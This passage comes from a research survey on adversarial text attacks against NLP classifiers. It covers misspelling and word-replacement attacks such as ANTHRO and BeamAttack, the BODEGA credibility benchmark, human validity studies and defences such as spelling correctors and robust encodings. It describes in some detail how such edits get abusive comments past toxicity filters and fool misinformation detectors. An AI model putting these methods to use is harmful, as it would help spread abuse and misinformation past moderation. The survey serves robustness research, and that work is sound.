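If 24% of replacements are valid, an attack that changes three words has only a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance of being valid. This formula assumes that the validity of each replacement is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues think this assumption overestimates the attacks' validity, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes.

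However, their definition also counts a whole attack as invalid if one replacement is poor, even if the text would still have its original label. For example, a news item about football is still a sports item when one of its verbs is wrong. The estimate therefore shows that these attacks rarely preserve the full meaning, despite claims that they do, but it doesn't show that 96% of the labels had become incorrect.

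Despite BAE's results, similarity scores are of some use. Across all 400 replacements, people were more likely to accept those with higher word and sentence similarity. Hauser and colleagues also found that people accepted some replacements well below the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98.

### Why these results don't carry over to typing errors

A word replacement fails when the attack picks a word with a different meaning. A misspelling usually doesn't introduce another word, so the meaning survives if the reader can work out the original. The percentages from Hauser and colleagues and the ratings collected by Morris and colleagues therefore can't serve as estimates for misspelling attacks. If readers recovered 95% of misspelled words (an invented figure), they would fully recover a text with three misspellings about 86% of the time (0.95³).

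The thresholds don't carry over either. A table of counter-fitted vectors usually has no row for a misspelling like "gaced", so the 0.9 threshold can't apply. Someone would have to set new thresholds using human judgements of misspelled text.

A reader may not notice that "movie" has replaced "film", but "flim" is obviously a misspelling. For attacks that misspell words, the more relevant question is how readers react to an error they can see.

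### How suspicious do altered texts look?

Tonni and colleagues studied this with the film reviews they had altered using four attacks. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw one sentence at a time and rated it from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it). No worker saw two versions of the same sentence. The workers gave 3,715 ratings of about 3,000 sentences.

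| Text | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

People found misspelled reviews more suspicious than those with TextFooler's replacements. Ratings of the misspelled reviews differed from ratings of the originals by a statistically significant amount, while the differences for TextFooler and GeneticAttack narrowly missed significance. Still, the average rating for misspelled reviews was on the human side of the midpoint, and people rated only 30% of these reviews as probably or certainly altered.

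The study may have made misspellings look worse than they would in ordinary use. The attack could misspell up to half the words in a review, so the result does not describe a text with a single typing error. The instructions also told the workers that an algorithm had altered some sentences by changing "characters, words, etc.", which may have led them to treat typing errors as signs of tampering.

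The three workers rating each sentence also disagreed often, and all gave the same rating for only 43 of 315 sentences. The conclusion can also depend on how researchers divide the scale. If only a rating of 1 counts as trusting the text, 71% of the altered sentences count as suspicious, but so do 61% of the originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), an earlier survey of nine word-replacement attacks, asked a yes-or-no question, and people judged 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals to be computer-altered.

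The usual similarity measures barely predict how suspicious people find a text. BLEURT had the strongest correlation with the suspicion ratings in Tonni and colleagues' data, at −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict suspicion from the text and other features, such as grammatical errors. Its predictions correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of new sentences. When they added the model to TextFooler as a filter, people preferred the filtered version in 18 of 23 pairs. This is promising, but the researchers had selected those pairs because the filter could improve them.

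### How close do altered texts look next to the original?

The same team studied how close altered texts seem to the originals in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), a paper for the 2025 workshop of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA). They showed Mechanical Turk workers both texts together, with the changed words in colour, and had them rate the closeness from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

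TextFooler produced all the altered texts, and people rated how close each was to its original, with 1 meaning very close. The average rating was 2.94 for 603 pairs of film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from Trustpilot. Only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of the customer reviews received a 1. TextFooler's changes had seemed fairly natural to people who saw them without the originals, so a text can avoid suspicion even though its meaning has changed.

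Changed names stood out among the errors, and pairs containing one had an average rating of 3.12. In one customer review, cables that an importer bought "from the us and china" became yarn bought "from the us and porcelain". Wrong inflections and foreign words had no significant effect on the ratings, although the study had only 22 examples with foreign words. Together, the three types of error explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

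Tonni and colleagues then added filters against all three types and applied them to the 449 customer reviews that people had rated 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247 (55%) of them. Some of this improvement would probably have appeared without the filters, because most texts had only one rating, and a text that one person rates very poorly will often get a better rating from another. Rating some unchanged texts again would have shown how large this effect was.

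The paper also tested an automatic measure of readability, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.85 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher readability scores mean easier text. The average score fell from 50.9 to 46.8 after the attack, but the score had no clear relationship to the improvement in people's ratings. It would be even less useful for misspellings, because replacing "contenders" with "contelders", for example, keeps the same number of syllables and leaves the score unchanged.

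### Misspellings that people really write

Le and colleagues' attack, ANTHRO, takes another approach to keeping misspellings readable, collecting them from existing texts instead of inventing them by rule. The collection contains over 600,000 misspellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts and comments on news sites. Many are deliberate, such as those that repeat letters or replace them with digits.

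To match a misspelling to a word, ANTHRO uses sound as well as spelling. It extends Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. ANTHRO's version also recognises lookalikes such as "0" for "o". In its usual setting, it accepts a misspelling if

- the first two letters match,
- the rest of the word has the same sound code, and
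- the character edit distance is at most one.

This filter catches the two errors that the simpler filters let through. In ordinary Soundex, "dumb" is D510 and "dub" is D100, while "garbage" is G612 and "garage" is G620. But the filter also makes mistakes. It rejects "gabrage" for "garbage" because swapping the "r" and "b" changes the order of the digits, though most readers could probably still recognise the word. Le and colleagues also list "sht" as a misspelling of "shot", but many people would read it as a swear word.

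Human judges compared ANTHRO with TextBugger on toxic comments that both attacks had got past BERT. They saw the original and both altered versions, and chose the one that better preserved the meaning. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.82 with Mechanical Turk workers and 0.75 with professional annotators. It scored 0.71 and 0.70 when the judges chose which version a person was more likely to have written. All four preferences were statistically significant, though each comparison seems to rest on only about 45 to 50 responses.

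The gain in quality came with a somewhat lower success rate. ANTHRO's attacks on BERT succeeded in 71% to 82% of cases on three datasets of abusive comments, compared with 76% to 94% for TextBugger.

Le and colleagues also checked how many misspellings of offensive words appeared in real comments. They found 82% of ANTHRO's misspellings and 52% of TextBugger's on Reddit, compared with 56% and 7% in news comments. This comparison favours ANTHRO because its collection already included text from both kinds of source. Still, the test is a simple filter that needs no encoder, and others can probably read a misspelling that many people have written.

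### Can subword divergence serve as a filter?

A limit on subword divergence would be a poor filter for quality. Jaccard distance is 1 for every misspelling of a single-token word, so it can't separate the readable "taaasty" from something unreadable. Over a whole sentence, the distance can be smaller for an edit that changes the meaning than for a misspelling that preserves it. In the example about the two contenders, a limit of 0.2 would reject the misspelling "contelders" and accept the inserted "not".

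Such a limit would also weaken the attack without making its texts easier to read. It would remove misspellings that break up important words, and those misspellings are often the ones that fool the classifier. The resulting low success rate could make a model look robust when the filter had only removed the texts that would have fooled it.

Subword divergence is more useful for finding edits than for judging them. An attacker can use it to choose which misspellings to query first, as WordPiece filtration appears to do, but needs a separate check for whether people can read them. A reasonable combination for misspellings would be a dictionary check, a small edit distance, a rule about sound or letter position, and evidence that people write the misspelling or can recover the word. None of these depends on the victim's tokeniser, so they don't share its errors. Human readers would still need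 to check a sample of the final texts, because a misspelling can pass all four checks and still leave the meaning unclear in context.

### Does an edit have to go unnoticed?

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that misspellings are of little use against real systems, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them, and that they are acceptable only for making models more robust.

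*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite position. Someone who wants to post an insult needs the content filter to let it through and the target to understand it, but doesn't mind if the spelling looks strange. The pirated documents that Morris and colleagues mention are a similar case.

ANTHRO's results support this view. Its misspellings are often conspicuous, and people already write them online. In a test on 200 toxic texts, combining them with TextBugger's candidates reduced the precision of Perspective API, which news sites and forums use to detect toxic comments, to 0.12. Even after software had normalised accents and lookalike characters and corrected the spelling, ANTHRO succeeded in 74% of cases on average across BERT and RoBERTa, and TextBugger in 66%.

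The survey's objection is stronger when the attacker also has to win a reader's trust. Tonni and colleagues mention fake reviews and phishing emails, which must get past a classifier and then convince a person. Standard security advice is to look for errors in emails, so a misspelling that gets past the spam filter may alert the recipient. The edit still doesn't have to be invisible, since a reader can notice a typing error and assume the writer was in a hurry.

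The right filter therefore depends on what the attacker needs from the reader. A toxic message meant to evade a toxicity classifier only has to stay clear. A fake review must also look like something a customer would write. Credibility classification is the most demanding case, because a visible error may itself change the correct label.

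## How should attack success and classifier robustness be measured?

A filter changes the measured success of an attack as well as the quality of its texts, because it decides which altered texts count. Earlier sections compared attacks mainly by success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that become errors, and by the number of queries per text. Two other measures are common:

- After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.
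- The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and an attack changes the label of 630 of those 900. The success rate is 630 ÷ 900, or 70%. The classifier is still right about 270 of the 1,000 texts, so its after-attack accuracy is 27%. The two figures are linked:

after-attack accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − success rate)

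Suppose that people read the 630 altered texts and reject half of them because the meaning has changed. The classifier may have been right to change its label for those 315 texts, so they are not evidence of an error.

| | All label changes | Only those that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 630 | 315 |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 35% |
| After-attack accuracy | 27% | 58.5% |

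The 35% may understate what the attack could do, because the attack stopped searching each text as soon as the label changed. If the search had also filtered edits by the reviewers' standard, it might have found valid edits for some of the 315 rejected texts.

The success rate can also make a poor classifier look robust. If another classifier labels only 600 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack changes 60% of those labels, the attack's success rate is lower than 70%, but the classifier's after-attack accuracy is only 24%.

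### Surviving one attack

A classifier's true robustness is the share of texts it labels correctly both as written and after any permitted edit. An attack tries only some of these edits, so it can miss one that causes an error. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robustness, provided that every label change counted is a real error. In the example, half of the label changes behind the 27% figure were invalid, so the upper bound is 58.5% rather than 27%.

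A different attack can lower the bound. Suppose it finds valid edits for 300 of the 900 texts, including 150 on which the original attack also succeeded. Together the attacks succeed on 315 + 300 − 150 = 465 texts, which leaves an accuracy of 43.5%. More attacks can lower the figure further, but only a proof covering every permitted edit can show that it has reached the true value.

### BODEGA

Most studies limit how much of a text an attack may change and then count the classifier's errors. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, argue that such a limit is not easy to set for credibility, because it is unclear how many words of a news story can be swapped before it stops being credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, instead scores an attack only if it changes the classifier's label, and bases the score on how similar the altered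 text is to the original.

It covers four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack:

| Task | Text | What counts as non-credible |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A news article | It comes from a strongly partisan source |
| Propaganda | A sentence from a news article | It contains a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim |
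| Rumours | A Twitter post with replies | The post spreads a rumour |

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions, which they trained from scratch. The others were BERT and two versions of Google's generative model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker can see the classifier's scores and training data, but not its weights. The attacker can also make unlimited queries, although the benchmark records them.

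The score for one altered text is

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Its three parts are as follows:

- Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it does not.
- The semantic score is the similarity that BLEURT, the BERT-based measure from the previous section, gives to the two texts, limited to values from 0 to 1. For longer texts, it is an average over matching sentences.
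- The character score is 1 − (character edit distance ÷ length of the longer text).

An attack's overall score is the average across all the texts, so a high score means the attack works well and the classifier is fragile.

One propaganda sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and has 131 characters. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, tested 26 versions before changing "Despite" to "Given". The BiLSTM classifier had labelled the original as propaganda with 94.76% confidence, and it labelled the changed sentence as not propaganda with 54.65% confidence. The edit distance is 6, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or 0.954. The BODEGA score multiplies this by a semantic score and by 1 if the label changed or 0 if it did not. With an invented semantic score of 0.80, the result here would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.954 = 0.76.

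Przybyła and colleagues consider this a small change in meaning. That is debatable, since "given" presents the hysteria as a reason for the conclusion and "despite" presents it as an obstacle.

Other high-scoring edits clearly change the meaning. In a fact-checking example, a one-character edit changed the year from 1986 to 1987 in a claim about when the American film *Hannah and Her Sisters* was released. The evidence now refutes the claim, so the correct label is different. The researchers read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of the four tasks in BERT-Attack's run against the BiLSTM, and found a large change in meaning in 14 of the 80. The share is probably higher among texts with lower scores.

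BODEGA's confusion rate also differs from an attack success rate. In the untargeted version of the benchmark, any changed prediction counts, even if the original prediction was wrong. With two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. If the attack in the example above also changed 80 of the 100 originally wrong predictions, confusion would be 71%, but accuracy would be 35% rather than 27%. The targeted version avoids this problem by attacking only non-credible texts that the classifier has correctly recognised.

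### Are newer models easier to fool?

The abstract of the BODEGA paper reports that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure is the relative difference between two BODEGA scores, not between two success rates. In the targeted fact-checking test, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma, which is about 27% higher. The table gives the best attack's score for each targeted test.

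| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was the most robust model on three of the four tasks, but the larger Gemma was far more robust on hyperpartisan news. In the untargeted results, however, the larger Gemma was more robust than BERT on propaganda as well (0.44 compared with 0.50), and the two were almost equal on rumours. A larger and more accurate model is therefore not necessarily more robust, but the results don't show that size makes a model less robust. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a less compute-intensive method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which could have affected the comparison.

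These scores are little evidence of how well the classifiers handle misspellings, because only one of the eight attacks, DeepWordBug, edits characters, and it makes random typos without testing them. Averaged over the four classifiers, DeepWordBug changed 19% to 33% of labels, depending on the task, compared with 62% to 90% for BERT-Attack. Charmer was much more effective than DeepWordBug on film reviews and news topics, so a stronger character-level attack might change more labels here too.

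### When people disagree with the score

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a shared task built on BODEGA, in which six teams competed to produce better attacks. The organisers added tweets with misinformation about COVID-19 as a fifth task. They also replaced Gemma with a version of RoBERTa that they had trained on successful BERT-Attack examples to make it more robust.

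They also checked 100 successful attacks from each team by hand, all from the fact-checking test against RoBERTa. Two people judged whether each altered text kept its meaning, and a third settled disagreements. The last column below is the product of the two before it, the same correction that reduced 70% to 35% in the example.

| Team | Main edits | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Of these, meaning kept | Labels changed with meaning kept |
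|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replacing or deleting words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters, splitting words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replacing words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Lookalike characters, replacing words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

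The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores have the lowest corrected success rates, and the three teams that edited characters have the highest corrected rates. The average BLEURT semantic score was higher for TextTrojaners (0.84) than for MMU_NLP (0.78), even though TextTrojaners' texts rarely kept their meaning and MMU_NLP's nearly always did.

Word replacement is especially risky in fact checking, where changing a name or a year can make a true claim false. In *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, He, Song and Massey (2024) first took replacements from a language model, which might suggest "hate" for "love" in "I love you". They switched to words with nearby vectors where possible, but their attack could still replace up to half the words in a text.

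The human results come from one task and one classifier. Word replacement might do better on hyperpartisan news, where changing a single word rarely alters the message of a long article. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged only meaning, so the 99% for lookalike characters doesn't show that readers would think such texts look normal.

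### BeamAttack's 99%

The attack that TextTrojaners entered is an extension of an earlier method called BeamAttack. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report a success rate of over 99%. The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the words by their importance to the prediction.
2. Hide an important word and ask RoBERTa for the likeliest words to fill the gap. Deleting the word or leaving it alone are also options.
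3. Submit each version to the victim and keep the best ones, usually between 10 and 60, judged by how far the score for the original label falls.
4. Continue from all of these versions until a set number, usually ten, have changed the label. Return the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

BeamAttack keeps several versions of the text at each step, while the greedy attacks in earlier sections keep only one. A replacement that looks second-best at first can therefore still be part of the final text.

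The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the paper's analysis gives 6,503 successes, or 97.16%. That percentage is consistent with 6,693 attempts, as the five tasks contain 2,231 texts and each was attacked on three classifiers. The success rate was 100% in several tests but only 80% for rumours with BERT.

Both figures count successful edits whether or not they preserve meaning. RoBERTa fills the gap without seeing the original word, so its suggestions fit the sentence but may mean something else. BLEURT is used only to choose among versions that have already fooled the classifier, and the attack sets no minimum score. In one claim, the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

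The reviewers in the shared task judged that 63% of the sampled texts had changed in meaning and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues also found that the attack had inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, perhaps because these words pushed the classifiers towards one label. The high success rate therefore shows that the search can nearly always change the label when almost any replacement is allowed, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail on a text that still makes the original claim.

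### When can two success rates be compared?

Success rates can be used to compare two attacks only if the filters, search budget, dataset and victim model are the same. Morris and colleagues, for example, eliminated most of TextFooler's successes by making its filters stricter, without changing its search method.

The search budget can matter just as much. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) limited attackers to 50 queries per text, because social media sites are thought to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day, and used BeamAttack's smallest settings to suit that limit. The table compares BeamAttack's success against BERT under this limit with the results Fazla and colleagues obtained without one.

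| Task | Average queries without a limit | Labels changed without a limit | Labels changed with 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 1,373 | 98% | 24% |
| Fact checking | 1,391 | 100% | 10% |
| Rumours | 10,619 | 80% | 4% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 4,328 | 100% | 0% |

Which attack is stronger depends on the query limit. BeamAttack tests the importance of each word before it replaces any, so on a long article it uses up a 50-query limit before it can try many replacements. Under that limit, a simple attack that submits rephrasings from a language model changed 30% of the labels on hyperpartisan news. BeamAttack showed an advantage only when Przybyła and colleagues allowed 250 queries.

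Extra queries also bring diminishing gains. In a test by Fazla and colleagues on 30 propaganda sentences, keeping 100 versions at each step instead of 10 raised the number of queries per sentence from 531 to about 16,500, but raised the BODEGA score only from 0.44 to 0.55.

Results vary by dataset even when the attack and the type of classifier stay the same. In the shared task, BERT-Attack changed 96% of BERT's labels on hyperpartisan news but 44% on rumours. Text length can also make perturbation rates misleading. BeamAttack changed an average of 4.8% of the words in hyperpartisan news articles, which is about 15 words in an article of average length (314 words). Changing one word in a 22-word propaganda sentence gives a rate of 4.5%.

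Attack success also depends on which classifier is attacked. In propaganda detection, BERT-Attack changed 80% of the BiLSTM's labels, 70% of BERT's and 32% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's lower figure doesn't show that it is robust to attacks in general, because its additional training had used examples from BERT-Attack, and OpenFact's attack changed 93% of RoBERTa's labels.

BERT's results on hyperpartisan news show the same danger of relying on a single attack. DeepWordBug changed 29% of the labels, while OpenFact and TextTrojaners each changed 100%. Nobody checked by hand how many of those texts kept their meaning, so BERT's true robustness could lie anywhere between these results. But a researcher who had tried only DeepWordBug would not have known that other attacks could change far more labels.

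### A control for the tokeniser

Overall success rates can't show whether the tokeniser is responsible for a classifier's weakness. In BODEGA, the BiLSTM and BERT use the same WordPiece tokeniser, but the best targeted attack on fact checking scored 0.59 against the BiLSTM and 0.41 against BERT. The same tokens can evidently harm some models more than others. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, an experiment has to change the tokens while keeping the model and edit size fixed.

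Part of the control needs only one classifier. It can use the same kind of pairs as the proposed test with human readers. Each pair consists of two misspellings of one important word, both at the same character edit distance from the original. The fragmented version breaks the word into many pieces, while the intact version leaves most of its tokens in place. The researcher submits both versions and records the score for the correct label and whether the predicted label changes.

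If the experiment tests several misspellings of each kind and keeps the most harmful, it needs to test the same number of both kinds. Otherwise the kind with more misspellings has more chances to succeed.

Suppose the experiment has 1,000 such pairs. Both versions change the label in 200 pairs, only the fragmented version does in 120, and only the intact version does in 60. The success rates are then 32% for the fragmented versions and 26% for the intact ones. If fragmentation made no difference, the 180 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split of 120 to 60 would be very unlikely by chance.

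This still leaves other explanations, such as that the fragmented version might contain a rarer combination of letters or damage a more informative part of the word. Repeating the test with another tokeniser can rule these out. This requires two models with the same architecture, training data and vocabulary size, one pre-trained with WordPiece and the other with, say, Unigram. The trial by Kumar and colleagues showed that fitting a new tokeniser to a finished model is not enough.

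The most informative misspellings are those that the two tokenisers treat in opposite ways. Suppose WordPiece fragments misspelling A but leaves B mostly intact, while Unigram does the reverse. If harm is the fall in the score for the correct label, then

tokeniser effect = (harm of A − harm of B with WordPiece) − (harm of A − harm of B with Unigram)

If misspelling A lowers the WordPiece model's score by 0.30 and misspelling B lowers it by 0.18, the difference is 0.12. If A lowers the Unigram model's score by 0.20 and B lowers it by 0.26, the difference is −0.06. The tokeniser effect is the first difference minus the second, or 0.18. An effect near zero would mean that A is more harmful than B however they are split. Two models can also differ by chance, so each would need several training runs.

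Researchers have run parts of this control. Formento and colleagues compared apostrophes, which always split a word, with inserted letters, but many of the letters would also have split the words. When Guo and colleagues transferred edits from GPT-2 to BERT, the model changed as well as the tokeniser, and the edits mostly involved whole words. Tsuji and colleagues separated the effect of the split from that of the misspelling, but in generative models, not in attacks on classifiers. The tests in BODEGA, the shared task and the BeamAttack paper vary the task, the attack and the victim, but never the tokeniser alone.

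The part that needs only one classifier would take little extra work. In its first round, Charmer submits over a thousand versions of a text, each differing from the original by one character, and many of them misspell the same word. A researcher who kept these queries and their scores could sort them by how WordPiece splits each misspelling, without querying the classifier again.

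## Which tokenisers, training methods and defences reduce the weakness?

A defender can choose a tokeniser that is less sensitive to typing errors, repair the text before it reaches the classifier, or train the classifier on damaged text. Most of these measures help against the errors they were designed for, but they often lower accuracy on clean text, and some fail badly against other kinds of edit.

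### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen generative models that differ only in their tokenisers. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. All had the same architecture, data source and number of training steps, and any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same vector in both models. The tokenisers were existing ones, including the WordPiece tokeniser of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT.

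The test consisted mainly of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers of five languages had altered in many ways. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

A model that correctly answers 95% of the original questions and 80.75% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 15%. The table gives the drops for seven of the tokenisers. The last column averages over all kinds of noise and all five languages.

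| Tokeniser | Type | Vocabulary | English, wrong key | English, missing letter | English, typos such as "doctro" | All noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Its own method | 32,000 | 22% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | 259 | 19% | 9% | 17% | 18% |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 20% | 9% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 12% | 17% | 8% | 22% |
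| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 24% | 14% | 11% | 24% |
| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | 15% | 19% | 10% | 25% |

No tokeniser does best on every kind of error. Comma has the smallest drop of the fourteen tokenisers for wrong keys but one of the larger drops for typos, and mBERT shows roughly the reverse. Many of the differences are small in absolute terms. The English part has 1,180 altered questions of 42 kinds, about 28 per kind, so one more wrong answer changes a figure by about four percentage points.

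Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, and the last column broadly fits this. The mBERT tokeniser splits only 10% of English words and Aya's splits 15%, compared with 56% for TokenMonster. English typos are an exception, since mBERT drops less than ByT5, which splits 87% of words. Across the whole benchmark, the researchers found no significant correlation between such measures of splitting and model performance.

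TokenMonster had the lowest average drop in accuracy across all alterations, at 17% compared with a mean of 24%. Its algorithm, unlike WordPiece's, looks ahead and revises its choices. The researchers suspect that the result comes from its consistency, since it uses the same token for "hello" with or without a space before it, whereas many tokenisers use two different tokens. But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, at 76% compared with a mean of 84%. Making the model larger helped little. With the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, the average drop was 26% for a model with 300 million parameters and 22% for one with 7 billion.

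These results do not show that BPE or WordPiece is itself safer, because the tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size, training languages and text clean-up. Training the models for the same number of steps also meant that they saw different amounts of text, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM, although a check with four models trained on equal amounts of text gave similar results. The errors were not chosen to fool a particular model, so the figures describe the effect of ordinary noise rather than attacks.

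*TokenBreak* (2025) tested nine models and found that how susceptible they were to manipulated text differed by tokeniser family. But the model family changed along with the tokeniser, so differences in training or architecture could equally explain the result.

### Letters and bytes as input

A byte-level tokeniser has no whole-word tokens for a typo to break up. In ByT5, "doctor" and "doctro" have the same six tokens in a different order, so their Jaccard distance is 0 and their token edit distance is 2. The mBERT tokeniser replaces the single token `doctor` with `doc` and `##tro`, a Jaccard distance of 1. Yet the ByT5 model had a larger drop than the mBERT model on English typos. It did much better on English spelling and grammar mistakes, with a drop of 4% compared with a mean of 11%. ByT5 also needs more compute to run because its inputs are far longer, with 4.4 tokens per English word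 compared with 1.15 for mBERT.

When Tao and colleagues changed characters at random, the character-level encoder CANINE lost less performance than BERT. But character-level input may be a weakness when an attacker chooses the changes deliberately. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) compared sentiment classifiers that took whole words, characters or WordPiece tokens as input, and found that the character and WordPiece models were more vulnerable than the word-level one.

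Their explanation is that a word-level model turns most misspellings into the same unknown token, so the attacker can remove a word but has little control over what replaces it. For a character or WordPiece model, almost every misspelling is a different input, which gives the attacker many more options to test. This fits the suggestion that misleading pieces matter more under attack than in ordinary typing. But the character-level classifiers were small recurrent networks without BERT-style pre-training, so CANINE or a ByT5-based classifier might be more robust.

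### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues proposed placing a separate word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order. It then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. "Beautiful" and the misspelling "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters doesn't affect the model's prediction, but removing or adding letters does change the representation.

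BERT classified 90.3% of film-review sentences correctly before any attack. With the corrector, it classified 88.3% correctly when the attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, 81.1% when the attacker could delete a letter, and 78.0% when the attacker could add one. When the attacker could choose among all the permitted kinds of edit, a single edit reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.8% without the corrector and 75% with it.

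The corrector also needs a rule for words outside its vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- Passing the word on unchanged left 10.2% of words wrong in a test with mixed errors.
- Replacing it with the neutral word "a" left 10.6% wrong.
- Asking a second corrector with a larger vocabulary left 6.9% wrong.

The most accurate corrector did not always give the most robust classifier. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, averaged over sentences:

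sensitivity = number of different inputs the classifier can receive ÷ number of misspellings tried

Suppose an attacker tries 20 misspellings of a rare word that the corrector does not know. If the corrector passes them on unchanged, the classifier can receive 20 different inputs, and the sensitivity is 1. If it replaces them all with "a", the classifier receives only one input, and the sensitivity is 0.05. The classifier loses the original word either way, but in the second case the attacker can't choose what replaces it.

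The repair for decorative characters, such as letters in circles, is simpler. The XGLM tokeniser converts them to ordinary letters before it splits the text. In TokSuite, the model using this tokeniser had an average drop of 9% on such text, while the other thirteen had drops of 58% to 67%. The conversion can destroy information, though, because it also turns "²" into "2".

### Giving similar spellings one form

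A corrector tries to find the word the writer intended. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) aims only to give the classifier the same input for a word and its misspellings, even if that input is sometimes the wrong word. For example, "aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet", and the method always maps it to "at", the more frequent word.

The method sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its cluster. It has to balance two aims. Stability is high when the misspellings of a word lead to few different replacements. Fidelity is high when different words, especially common ones, keep different replacements. Putting all words into one cluster would give perfect stability but leave the classifier nothing to work with. The clustering program therefore merges clusters as long as this raises

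γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

where γ sets the balance. Jones and colleagues used 0.3, the value that gave the best accuracy under attack on SST-2's development sentences.

The attacker could make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. The four words "the movie was miserable" then have 431,842,320 possible versions. The replacement step makes most of these identical. If the misspellings of a sentence's three words can lead to one, two and one replacements, the sentence has only 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 possible forms. In SST-2, 66% of sentences had only one. A researcher can therefore check every form and obtain the classifier's exact robustness, instead of the upper bound that an ordinary attack gives.

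| System | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random misspellings | 92.2% | 17.1% | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Accuracy under attack is exact in the last row and an upper bound in the other rows. Robust encodings lower clean accuracy by about ten percentage points, and by more when a task depends on exact wording. On the sentence-pair task MNLI, it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%.

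The guarantee also covers only the permitted edits. Standard Charmer can change first letters and insert spaces or punctuation, so the 80.7% figure does not measure how the system would perform against it.

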